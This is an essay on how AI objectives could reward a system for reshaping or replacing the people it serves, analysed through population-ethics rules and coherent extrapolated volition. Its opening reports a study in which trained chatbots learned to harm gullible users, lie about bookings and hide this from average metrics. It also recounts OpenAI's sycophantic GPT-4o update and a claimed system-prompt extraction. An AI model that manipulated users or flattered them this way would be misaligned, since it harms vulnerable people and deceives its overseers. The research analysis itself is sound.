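Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared when Williams and colleagues trained several Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

It is implausible that every user in the therapy setting would reward bad advice, so the researchers tried a version in which only 2 percent would. User profiles described these people as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still learn to tell the groups apart when the profiles did not describe the 2 percent as gullible. Treating the groups differently earned the highest score, because most users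 rewarded good advice while the 2 percent rewarded bad advice.

Such behaviour is hard to detect from averages. When 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and start discouraging users from making them.

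The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They argue the results matter if even a small share of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems likely. But they also say the chatbot mostly exploited flaws in how users gave feedback, rather than producing deep or lasting changes in what users wanted. The advice setting comes closest to the case of Bob, because there the chatbot steers people towards an experience that raises the ratings they give later.

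According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

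That explanation resembles the myopic objective, under which a reply that pleases someone today scores well even if they would later regret it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the result. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models devotes a whole section to avoiding sycophancy. Training may not have been the only cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI said it would revise both its training methods and these instructions. Its accounts describe how the model behaved but do not establish that it changed what users wanted.

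There is some evidence that a chatbot's influence can last. In *AI Companion Piece*, thezvi quotes research in which 36 to 42 percent of persuasive chatbots' effect on opinion remained after a month. Changing someone's opinions is different from changing what they want from life, but opinions affect how people rate what happens to them, and Carroll and colleagues model both kinds of change in the same way.

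Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences, because people form many of their wants by acting, using tools and dealing with others. Even asking people what they want can affect their answer, since they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should regulate how preferences develop, so that the changes are ones people endorse on reflection, rest on sound information and are free of manipulation. This standard describes what we want better than a high approval score does. But Bob might sincerely endorse his new beliefs after the AI has changed him, so a designer would still have to decide whose reflection counts.

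### From changing users to creating them

The recommender in Krueger and colleagues' simulation could change the proportions of ten types of visitor, but it could not add new types. Suppose a recommender could open its own accounts and its score counted their clicks. An account that always clicked on the same type of article would be perfectly predictable, so selection for accuracy would favour recommenders that opened many such accounts. This extends the simulation's logic to an action the simulation did not include. Nobody would be behind these clicks, so the site's owners would call them fraudulent, and the case is more like Yudkowsky's mannequins than like easily satisfied people.

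The experiments also leave out the resources needed to support people, the source of option B's advantage in the worked example. A loyal visitor in the news simulation takes up no more of a budget than a disloyal one, and the chatbots had no budget to divide among their users. The experiments therefore don't estimate how few resources an AI could use to satisfy a new person, or whether the savings would make up for the resources needed to create that person.

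Nobody told the recommenders to narrow their audience or the chatbots to single out gullible users, but training them on scores that sounded harmless produced both results. This makes it less safe to assume that an AI would go on serving its existing users just because nobody told it to do anything else. A designer who wants an AI to leave the population alone would need a score that doesn't reward it for changing who is counted, and a training method that doesn't reintroduce that incentive.

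## Rules for valuing the preferences of new people

An AI would gain nothing by creating people if its score left out everyone whose existence depended on its choices. Philosophers and others have proposed several similar rules, some that ignore new people and some that give them less weight. In the worked example, the 1,000 existing people reach 0.9 each in option A, while in option B the AI abandons them to create 100,000 easily satisfied people at 1.0 each. A rule blocks option B if A scores higher under it, but the rule may also have consequences that are harder to accept than option B.

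### People who will exist whatever the AI does

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer named the idea that we should count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do the "prior existence view". Under this view, the 1,000 existing people count but the 100,000 newcomers don't, because they exist only in option B. Option A therefore scores 900 and option B scores 0.

The rule fits the common opinion that a couple do nothing wrong by remaining childless, however happy their child would have been.

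A rule that counts only people who will exist whatever the AI chooses gives bad results when the choice affects who is born. Suppose the AI can either spend freely, giving the present generation a satisfaction level of 0.9 and the next 0.1, or save a little, giving them 0.89 and 0.9. The two policies would affect when couples meet and conceive, so different people would be born under each. Nobody in the next generation would exist under both policies, so the rule ignores all of them, and the AI spends freely to raise the present generation from 0.89 to 0.9. The rule would also let the AI create miserable servants for existing people, because the servants' misery wouldn't count. An exception for lives that are bad for the people living them would protect the servants, but not a generation at 0.1 whose lives were still just worth living.

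Treating the addition of a person as neutral also creates a consistency problem. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child who would reach 0.5, or the same child with better schooling, who would reach 0.9. If adding a child always leaves the world as good as before, both outcomes with a child are as good as childlessness, and so as good as each other. Yet the child is better off in one and nobody is worse off. The prior existence view sensibly ranks 0.9 above 0.5 if the couple are certain to have the child, because the child then counts. If they could remain childless, the child no longer counts and the view ranks the two outcomes equally.

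A defender can reply that ordinary moral judgments also depend on which options are available. Most people think you may either give up a leg to save a drowning stranger or refuse. But if giving up the leg could save two strangers, giving it up to save only one seems wrong. This is a fair reply for a couple deciding about one child. It is less reassuring for an AI that could prevent any birth, because childlessness would always be among its options, so no future child would ever count.

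### Counting only frustrated wants

Singer also considered treating each want as a debit in a moral ledger, cancelled when the want is satisfied. On this rule, a frustrated want makes the world worse, but creating a want and then satisfying it has no net effect. Option A scores -100 because a tenth of each existing person's wants are frustrated. Option B scores -1,000 because the existing people get nothing they want and the newcomers add 0 each, so option A ranks higher.

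But a world with nobody in it scores 0, which is higher than both. Singer rejected the debit model as an account of all preferences because it implies that we should not have children. The philosopher Christoph Fehige accepted the implication about empty worlds in "A Pareto Principle for Possible People" (1998). He compared a person's life to a barrel of water, which can't get any fuller once it is full and becomes slightly less full if you take out a glass. In the same way, he argued, a person with every want satisfied is morally neutral, and one frustrated want makes their life slightly worse than neutral.

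An AI with this rule might go beyond refusing to create people and kill or sterilize those who already exist. Suppose every generation consists of 1,000 people at 0.9, and so scores -100. Killing the present generation would score at worst -1,000, if it thwarted everything they wanted. Any future longer than ten generations would score lower than that. Making people infertile would score -200 if it left the present generation at 0.8, which is better than any future longer than two generations.

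The rule prevents the AI from neglecting existing people to create new ones. But if the AI had to give humanity successors, it would choose easily satisfied ones, because a generation with a satisfaction level of 1.0 scores 0 and an ordinary generation scores -100.

Knutsson (2024), an essay on the state of population ethics, defends views of this family, although its concern is suffering and other ills in general, not just frustrated wants. Knutsson thinks that adding people never makes things better in itself and that the best population size is zero. Some critics reject a theory because it implies that having children is wrong or that an empty world is best. In his view, they are relying on a judgment that many people don't share. He also recommends a theory by the philosopher Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Someone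 can believe that an empty world would be best and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring it about. A utility-maximising AI would have no separate rule against killing unless its designers built one in.

### A threshold for adding a life

Under critical-level rules, a life adds value only to the extent that its satisfaction exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is c, a person with satisfaction s contributes s - c, so anyone below the threshold lowers the total.

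Philosophers proposed such rules mainly to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The total view implies it. A thousand people at 0.9 total 900, but 90,001 people at 0.01 total 900.01. With a threshold of 0.5, each person at 0.01 would subtract 0.49, so no number of them could outweigh the thousand.

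Option B is not an example of the Repugnant Conclusion, because the newcomers are at the very top of the scale. That is why a moderate threshold does little to block it. At a threshold of 0.5, the scores are:

option A: 1,000 × (0.9 - 0.5) = 400

option B: 100,000 × (1.0 - 0.5) + 1,000 × (0 - 0.5) = 49,500

At a threshold of 1.0, option A scores -100 and option B scores -1,000, so option A wins. The debit model gives the same scores, because a threshold of complete satisfaction counts only frustrated wants. Option A wins only when the threshold is above 0.991, which means that a person who gets 99 percent of what they want makes the world worse by existing. As long as the AI measures welfare by the share of wants met, no threshold can exclude easily satisfied people without also excluding almost everyone else.

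The average view works like a critical-level rule if enough other people exist whatever the AI does. If a billion people elsewhere, whom the AI can't affect, have an average of 0.9, adding someone at 1.0 raises the overall average by about a tenth of a billionth, and adding someone at 0.5 lowers it by about four times as much. Each added person therefore counts in proportion to how far they are above or below 0.9. With that threshold, option A scores 0 and option B scores 9,100. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves results of this kind for several types of rule that don't simply add up welfare. It also argues that the populations our choices don't affect are much larger than the present and near-future human population, so the effect matters in practice.

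A threshold has two further drawbacks. One is that the Repugnant Conclusion returns in a weaker form, with lives just above the threshold instead of lives barely worth living. At a threshold of 0.5, the thousand people at 0.9 score 400, and 40,001 people at 0.51 score slightly more. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) points out that this may not seem very repugnant if the threshold is high enough, since everyone in the larger population would have a fairly good life.

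The other problem is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. Suppose torture puts a person at -1. At a threshold of 0.5, adding one tortured person changes the total by -1.5, while adding twenty people at 0.4 changes it by -2, so adding the tortured person counts as better. At a threshold of 1.0, adding one tortured person would count as better than adding twenty-one people at 0.9. Raising the threshold far enough to block option B therefore makes the Sadistic Conclusion much worse, because adding people like us would then lower the total.

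### Parfit's addict

The rules so far change how much a satisfied want counts. Another approach is to ask whether acquiring the want was good for the person.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined someone who offers to make your life better by addicting you to a drug. The drug gives no pleasure and does no harm. Its only effect is an overwhelming desire for more of it, and you will have a free lifetime supply. Parfit thought the addiction plainly wouldn't improve your life. It would if a life went better the more satisfied desires it contained, because it adds a strong desire that you can always satisfy. Parfit's explanation was that people also have global preferences, which are wishes about their whole life or a large part of it, including what they will want. Most of us would prefer never to have the addict's desire, even with the supply guaranteed.

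Global preferences explain what is wrong with altering people to want things that take fewer resources. In an earlier variation on the worked example, the AI alters the 1,000 existing people so that each needs only 10 units, and uses the rest of the budget to create 99,000 newcomers. The total is 100,000, as in option B. If new wants don't count when they go against a person's global preferences, the altered people add nothing and the total falls to 99,000.

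Option B still scores 100,000, because the newcomers never had other wants and the AI can create them with global preferences that approve of the wants they have. This is worse for the existing people, because an AI that was indifferent between altering and neglecting them would now score 1,000 points more by neglecting them. Their global preferences can't prevent this, because option B already puts them at 0, the lowest possible satisfaction. Even if each of them wanted only that the newcomers never exist, thwarting that wish would not lower the score further.

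A writer on LessWrong proposed global moral rules about which people it is good to create. Creating someone whose wants break these rules would be bad however satisfied that person became, just as giving someone an addiction is bad even if they can always feed it. The wants would still matter once the person existed. For example, torture gives its victim a desire for it to stop, and it is clearly good to satisfy that desire, even though it is bad that the victim ever had reason to want this.

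Another commenter asked whether enough satisfaction would make up for the original wrong. If creating the addiction loses x points and each dose gains y, more than x ÷ y doses would make it worthwhile overall. The writer answered that no number of doses could make up for it, even for an immortal addict, but was not sure how to measure how bad creating the addiction would be. Without such a measure, an AI couldn't decide how much to sacrifice to prevent it.

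It is also unclear what justifies these rules. People have no wishes before they exist, so the AI overrides none by creating people who are easier to satisfy. A rule against doing so has to be based on other people's wishes or on a judgment about which wants are worth having.

### Ranking complex wants above simple ones

*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* makes that judgment openly. It proposes asking, before creating anyone, whether the creature will have values like ours, such as friendship and knowledge, and whether it will live a good life without doing too much harm to others. If either answer is no, creating it is not good in itself, although it might still be worthwhile for the sake of others, as with a pet. The author would rather create an AI with human-like values than a human sociopath, because the test concerns values rather than species.

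If the newcomers in option B only want a stone to stay where it is, they fail the test and add nothing, so option A wins by 900 to 0. But Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds, which might enjoy love, knowledge and achievement in a virtual world that needs few resources, would pass the test. It would then give no reason to prefer option A, apart from any protection it gave people who already exist.

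The author also found that the ranking led to a circle. Consider three possible worlds:

- The animal world has happy animals with a total welfare of 100 and suffering animals with a total of -75.
- The human world has humans with a total welfare of 50 and the same suffering animals at -75.
- The empty world has nobody in it.

The author thought the animal world was better than the empty world because its total is 25. The empty world seemed better than the human world because it is wrong to create that much suffering for a smaller amount of human welfare. But the human world seemed better than the animal world because the only difference is that the human world has humans at 50 and the animal world has happy animals at 100, and humans rank higher. An AI trying to choose the best of the three would find that each is worse than one of the others.

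The author's first remedy was to stipulate that a population with a negative total can never be better than one with a positive total. The human world totals -25, so it is no longer better than the animal world, which breaks the circle. But the author noticed an odd result. If the human world already existed and the humans couldn't help the suffering animals, they might have a duty to create happy animals just to bring the total above zero, even though this would help none of the suffering ones.

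A critic then pointed out that the stipulation violates separability, the principle that people whom a choice doesn't affect should make no difference to which option is better. Suppose someone can create one happy human along with animals whose total welfare is -50. Under the stipulation, this would be wrong in an otherwise empty universe, because the total would be negative. But it would be allowed if animals with a total welfare of 100 already existed, even if they lived in a distant cluster of galaxies and never had any contact with the new human or animals.

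The author replied that harming animals to create a human is wrong, whereas declining to create happy animals harms no one. This answers the critic only if the animals that suffer already exist. If the -50 belongs to additional animals, the distinction between harming and not creating doesn't apply, and the dependence on distant galaxies remains.

The author's later revision distinguishes the two cases that had produced the circle: never creating the humans, and killing them to make room for more animals. On this view, it would be right to give up creating happy humans in order to prevent suffering animals from existing, and right to harm happy humans to help suffering animals that already exist, but wrong to harm happy humans in order to create extra happy animals. The distinction is plausible, and it rules out replacement whatever the newcomers want. But most of the protection for existing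 people now comes from the fact that they exist, much as it does under the prior existence view, and less comes from the complexity of their wants.

Putting human-like values strictly first would mean refusing to trade one happy human for a trillion happy mice, which the critic thought wrong. Parfit's late proposal for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion had a similar structure. According to *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018), his Imprecise Lexical View allows that some supremely good lives may be better than any number of lives barely worth living. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which no later letter can make up for a difference in the first. Such a view could favour existing people over stone-watchers only if it ranked lives by something other than the share of wants met, because stone-watchers score highest on that measure.

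### Giving less credit for near-copies

A commenter on the same post suggested valuing each additional human less than the one before, so that the AI would eventually have reason to create something else. The philosopher William MacAskill develops a more precise version of this idea in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney.

MacAskill begins with what he calls the monoculture problem. One world contains very different people with excellent lives. Another contains the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in the first. Most people would prefer the varied world, but two widely accepted principles together imply that the world of copies is better. The first is that raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would improve it. The second is that two worlds are equally good if they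 have the same number of people at each level of welfare, as the improved world and the world of copies do. Nearly every established theory would therefore imply that fixed resources are best used by finding the most efficient kind of life and repeating it.

On the saturation view, variety itself has value. MacAskill pictures every possible kind of experience as a point on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. As an area gets brighter, each further experience adds less light, and its brightness can never exceed a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of this map minus the total brightness of a corresponding map of bad experiences.

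In a simplified version of the theory, an area that receives x units of welfare has a brightness of x ÷ (x + 1). One unit gives a brightness of 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. To apply this to the worked example, let K be the maximum value that near-copies of one kind of person can contribute between them:

value of x points of satisfaction among near-copies = K × x ÷ (K + x)

K is also the number of fully satisfied copies needed to reach half the maximum. Suppose the 100,000 newcomers are near-copies of one another, while each existing person is different enough to have their own area.

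| K | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 474 | just under 1 |
| 100 | 892 | just under 100 |
| 1,000 | 899 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 900 | 90,909 |

Option A wins only if K is below about 907. In MacAskill's preferred version, K is far higher, and value grows almost in proportion to welfare until the number of near-copies is very large. His illustrative limit is so high that getting more than halfway to it would take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. With K that large, the newcomers' satisfaction would count almost in full, and option B would score about 100,000. The saturation view could stop an AI with the resources of many galaxies from filling them with one kind of person, but the AI in the worked example would still choose option B.

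The view also doesn't rule out large numbers of easily satisfied people who differ from one another. One might want a stone to stay still, another a certain number of stars to exist, and another a door to be blue. Whether these wants are different enough to light up different areas depends on how the designer draws the map. MacAskill suggests drawing it so that only variety worth having counts, which again requires a judgment about which wants are valuable. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by limiting how much of the map barely good lives can light up, but this limit doesn't apply to people whose satisfaction is 1.0. MacAskill's default is to count experiences rather than satisfied preferences, which would exclude someone who watched the stone and felt nothing, but not someone who enjoyed watching it.

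One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that a preference theory doesn't favour a monoculture. A copy of a woman who loves her husband and friends would be deceived if those people had never existed, so her most important wants would go unsatisfied. This seems right about people like her, but it gives the AI more reason to create people with simple wants, since a copy of a stone-watcher needs only a stone. The same reader pointed out that giving one person the first M&M ever eaten could be better than giving perfect bliss to any number of people, if enough others had already enjoyed the same kind of bliss. A high limit makes such cases remote but doesn't rule them out. Another reader thought the world of copies is better, since moving to the varied world would make some people worse off and benefit nobody.

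A reader with an identical twin asked whether discounting similar lives made his life worth less. MacAskill avoids some of this difficulty by comparing experiences instead of whole lives, because comparing whole lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. *Replication Ethics* (2017), an earlier discussion of how to value very similar lives, warns against applying the idea to present human societies. It suggests that any sensible measure of similarity might treat any two human lives in the near future as infinitely different, since other measures could become a disguised way of dehumanising people. It also points out that discounting similar lives strengthens the case for giving resources to Nozick's utility monster, because the monster is unique and humans resemble one another.

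MacAskill considers suffering the most serious difficulty for his view. If additional suffering of a familiar kind also counts for less and less, one barely good new life could outweigh any amount of added suffering in a world that already has enough of that kind. If suffering instead counts in full while the value of good lives has a limit, a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a nearly certain utopia.

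### What the impossibility theorems prove

It is no accident that every rule has a cost. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems showing that certain plausible conditions on ranking populations can't all be true together. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes one of the simplest, which has four conditions:

- Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
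- Raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- If a better-off group exists alongside a large enough worse-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, even at a level only a little above that of the worse-off group.
- If two populations are the same size and perfectly equal, the one in which everyone is better off is better.

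The conditions conflict in a case that starts with ten people at 0.9. By the second condition, raising them to 0.91 and adding 990 people at 0.01 doesn't make the outcome worse. By the third, moving all 1,000 to 0.02 doesn't make it worse either, assuming that 990 is a large enough group. By the fourth, then raising all 1,000 to 0.03 is a definite improvement. A thousand people at 0.03 are therefore better than ten at 0.9. The same steps work from any starting population with very high welfare, so they contradict the first condition.

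Another of Arrhenius's theorems shows that every complete ranking of populations must accept at least one of six conclusions. The Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions are two of them. The others are that:

- a population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size even though it is less happy in total and less equal
- a population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off
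- adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better
- no number of excellent lives can compensate for one person's life going from slightly good to slightly bad.

The theorems leave open that some rules are better than others, and that someone could reasonably accept one of these conclusions. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and a critical-level rule with a positive threshold implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Knutsson rejects the premises, writing that most of the theorems assume that greater happiness for some people can compensate for another person's life going badly, which he considers immoral. Forethought's draft instead restricts the steps in the argument. Adding people and then levelling everyone down would be acceptable only if it preserved the variety of lives, which a population made up entirely of barely good lives can't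 do.

The draft also cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some technical conditions, only critical-level rules satisfy separability. The total view is the critical-level rule with a threshold of zero. Anyone who accepts those conditions but rejects all critical-level rules, including the total view, must let distant people affect which option is better. The ranking of complex wants and the saturation view both have this drawback.

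### Whether an AI should have a single ranking

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty. Learning the objective from human judgments wouldn't help, because those judgments contain the same conflicts. He also thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to simply accept one of the conclusions while people disagree so much about them. He proposes instead to make the AI uncertain about how to rank outcomes.

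One way to do this is to let the AI treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. In the four-step argument, it would have to do so at two or more steps, because definite answers at three would settle the fourth. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one must be 25 percent or higher. In general, Eckersley proves that for an argument with n steps, at least one condition must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

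Uncertainty about which view is right would not by itself protect the existing people. Suppose the AI is 99 percent confident in the prior existence view and 1 percent confident in the total view, and chooses the option with the highest expected score. Option A scores 900 on both views. Option B scores 0 on the prior existence view and 100,000 on the total view, for an expected score of 1,000, so the AI chooses option B. An AI that averages over several rankings in this way in effect has a single utility function.

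The result depends on how the AI acts when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests several strategies, one of which is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask people. An AI using this strategy would choose option A, because it is 99 percent confident that A is better, but it would choose option B if it became equally confident in the total view. Eckersley admits that none of the strategies for acting on incomparable outcomes is ideal, and doing nothing can be as harmful as acting.

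He also conjectures, without offering a proof, that a powerful AI with a certain and open-ended objective will almost always try to take power away from others, while an uncertain one will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of objectives. An AI that was certain of the prior existence view would have no reason to replace the existing people, though it might still take control from them to satisfy their wants. For option B, the content of the objective matters at least as much as the AI's certainty about it.

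### The rules compared

The scores below assume that the newcomers in option B are near-copies of one another and want very little.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Verdict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior existence view | 900 | 0 | A | Ignores future people whenever the choice affects who is born |
| Frustrated wants only | -100 | -1,000 | A | Ranks an empty world highest, and prefers easily satisfied descendants to ordinary ones |
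| Critical level of 0.5 | 400 | 49,500 | B | Accepts the Sadistic Conclusion without blocking the result |
| Critical level of 1.0 | -100 | -1,000 | A | Treats almost every ordinary life as making the world worse |
| Global preferences | 900 | 100,000 | B | Protects people from alteration but not from replacement |
| Complex wants first | 900 | 0 | A | Violates separability, and allows newcomers with cheap but human-like wants |
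| Saturation view, K = 100 | 892 | just under 100 | A | Discounts people for resembling others, even in small populations |
| Saturation view, very high K | 900 | about 100,000 | B | Limits near-copies only in enormous populations, and can make extra suffering count for little |

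## What coherent extrapolated volition takes in and what it acts on

For every rule in the comparison above, a designer must decide how much new people count. CEV leaves that decision to existing people as they would be if they were better informed and wiser. Whether CEV blocks option B, in which the AI abandons 1,000 existing people to create 100,000 easily satisfied ones, depends on whose minds the AI studies and how it uses what it learns.

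### From Fred's mistake to a plan for an AI

In Yudkowsky's example of the two boxes, Fred wants a diamond but doesn't know it is in box B. To help him, the AI needs that fact and a model of his mind, which shows what he is after. It then works out what the same mind would choose if it also knew where the diamond was. This extrapolation is so short that most people would say Fred wants box B.

Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and chance events along the way might change his answer. But some of his wishes already bear on the question. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

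CEV's definition sets four conditions that the real Fred would have to meet before his answer should count. One is that he "knew more", which means having the facts he now lacks. For option B, those facts might include what the newcomers' lives feel like to them, if they feel like anything, and what the existing people would go through as their resources ran out.

If people "thought faster", they would have more time and ability to reason from what they know. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Someone who likes the sound of "as many satisfied people as possible" might likewise work out that it favours option B, and would then have to drop the slogan or accept that option.

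If people "were more the people we wished we were", the wishes they disown would count for less. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. This condition could count against creating new people if someone disowned a taste for ruling over creatures who are easy to please, or in favor of it if they disowned the selfishness that makes them unwilling to share resources with strangers.

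Finally, if people "had grown up farther together", they would have had longer to influence one another. Real people change their minds by arguing and living with others, so the AI should account for that influence rather than predict what each person would conclude alone. Yudkowsky admits that the AI probably can't predict social life in detail and would have to rely on the general features it can predict.

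He also wants the AI to track how unpredictable a person's improved wishes are ("spread"), how far they contradict one another ("muddle"), and how hard they would be to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). When spread and muddle grow too large, a newly built AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

Coherent extrapolated volition produces a decision about what the AI should do, which might be to replace the procedure with different code. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" rather than find the best possible future for them. An AI that stopped at first aid would have much less reason than a utility-maximising AI to spend its whole budget on newly created people.

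The AI starts from the minds of people alive today, who want, among other things, to live and to be free. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, also starts from "currently existing humans".

### Two ways of keeping score

The difference between CEV and the AI in Wei Dai's formula is easier to see if both goals are written as sums. The open-population objective adds up satisfaction over whoever exists in an outcome w:

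open score of w = sum of s_i(w), over every person i who exists in w

The fixed-population objective adds up how highly the people in the base, the set whose minds the extrapolation starts from, value that outcome:

fixed score of w = sum of v_i(w), over every person i in the base

Here s_i(w) is how satisfied person i is in outcome w, from 0 to 1, and v_i(w) is how much i would value the whole outcome on reflection, measured in units of i's own satisfaction. The base stays the same whatever the AI does.

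If the existing people care only about their own satisfaction, the fixed score is 900 for option A and 0 for option B, while the open score is 900 for option A and 100,000 for option B. Creating one more satisfied person at nobody's expense raises the open score by 1, even if everyone alive objects. It raises the fixed score only if people in the base welcome the newcomer, and lowers it if they object.

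If people are selfish, the fixed score gives the same figures as the prior existence view, which counts only the welfare of those who will exist whatever the AI does. But the fixed score counts what people want for the world, so future people can affect it if those now alive care about them. In the earlier choice between spending freely (0.9 for the present generation and 0.1 for the next) and saving a little (0.89 and 0.9), spending was better on the prior existence view. Suppose each person now alive gives the next generation's average satisfaction a weight of a. Spending is then worth 0.9 + 0.1a to each of them, and saving is worth 0.89 + 0.9a. Saving is better if a is above 0.0125, which means people care about their successors more than an eightieth as much as about themselves.

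The fixed score would count new people's suffering only to the extent that people in the base cared about it, so new people have no protection of their own. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, might support a rule that lets anyone with computing power do what they like with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. The rule would not harm the voters, and he thought such a result was a real possibility.

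On Arbital's account, an AI following CEV acts where most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. It would stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it stopped, but would let people choose their own pizza toppings. Unlike CEV, an AI that maximises a sum has to pick the highest-scoring outcome even when people are bitterly divided about it. CEV would need broad agreement before it created anyone, so option B probably faces a harder test under CEV than under the fixed score, though this depends on how CEV combines divided wishes.

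### How much concern for new people is enough

Under the fixed score, everything depends on what goes into v. Suppose each of the 1,000 existing people values their own satisfaction plus a small amount k for every satisfied new person:

option A: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

option B: 1,000 × (0 + k × 100,000) = 100,000,000 × k

Option B scores higher once k exceeds 0.000009. At that point, each existing person values a newcomer's complete satisfaction about 111,000 times less than their own, yet would give up everything they have to create the newcomers. Many people would probably say they care more than that about a stranger, although caring about a stranger who exists is different from wanting to create one.

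The threshold is so low partly because the sum counts each newcomer 1,000 times, once for every existing person who cares. Together, the existing people give each newcomer a weight of 1,000 × 0.000009, or 0.009, the same weight at which option B overtook option A when the AI simply added up satisfaction. If there were 8 billion existing people and still 100 newcomers for each of them, the threshold for k would be about one part in a trillion. A designer could prevent the repeated counting by including only what people want for their own lives, but the AI would then also ignore their wishes for the next generation and go back to spending freely.

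Concern for people who already exist raises the threshold for k only modestly. If everyone cared about each of ten friends and relatives as much as about themselves, option A would be worth 9.9 to each person, and k would have to exceed 0.000099.

Greater wealth would not necessarily help either. A commenter on Arbital argued that growth could remove the conflict for people who only want happy, normal lives, but that many people also have preferences about the wider world, which almost inevitably compete because satisfying them takes resources. If the budget in the example were 10,000 times larger, the AI could keep every existing person at 0.9 with a ten-thousandth of it. But taking 1,000 units from one of them would still support 100 more newcomers, and the fixed score would still rise if k were above 0.000009.

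Some people's concern may level off as the numbers grow. Someone might be glad that a thousand new people exist and hardly any gladder about a million. Suppose N satisfied newcomers are worth this much to each existing person:

value of N newcomers = L × N ÷ (N + 1,000)

L is the most that any number of newcomers could be worth, and the first 1,000 bring half of it.

| What each existing person values | Option A | Option B |
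|---|---|---|
| Own satisfaction only | 900 | 0 |
| Own satisfaction, plus 0.000001 per newcomer | 900 | 100 |
| Own satisfaction, plus 0.00001 per newcomer | 900 | 1,000 |
| Own satisfaction, plus concern that levels off at L = 0.5 | 900 | 495 |
| Own satisfaction, plus concern that levels off at L = 2 | 900 | 1,980 |

With L at 0.5, a million newcomers would bring option B to only 499.5, and no number of newcomers would bring it to 500. Option A beats option B no matter how many people the AI adds, as long as L is no higher than the 0.9 that each existing person would lose.

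Even then, the AI would probably create some newcomers, since it could choose a mixture. With L at 0.5, it could take 6.5 percent of each existing person's resources and support 6,500 newcomers. If satisfaction fell in proportion, the existing people would drop from 0.9 to about 0.84, but the newcomers would be worth 0.43 to each of them, and the total would be about 1,275. This differs from an AI abandoning the existing people to improve its score, because they would themselves think the loss worthwhile. Once the base is fixed, the AI would create new people only if the existing people would want them enough.

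### A goal that leaves out whose wishes count

A builder might try to write CEV down as "maximise how satisfied extrapolated volitions are". This does not specify whose volitions count, and if the AI applies it to whoever exists in each outcome, the original problem returns. Extrapolation would not make the newcomers harder to please. The AI could design people who want only for a stone to stay where it is, and would still want only that if they had all the facts and a thousand years to think. The newcomers would stay at 1.0, and option B would still total 100,000. The existing people might be appalled on reflection, but option B already puts them at 0, so their reaction would not lower the total.

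The mistake could be hard to spot in a program, because "all living people" might be either a list the AI draws up once or a description it reapplies to every future it considers. A club has a similar problem if it does whatever most members want and its secretary can admit new members on the morning of a vote. The club can solve this by closing its membership roll beforehand.

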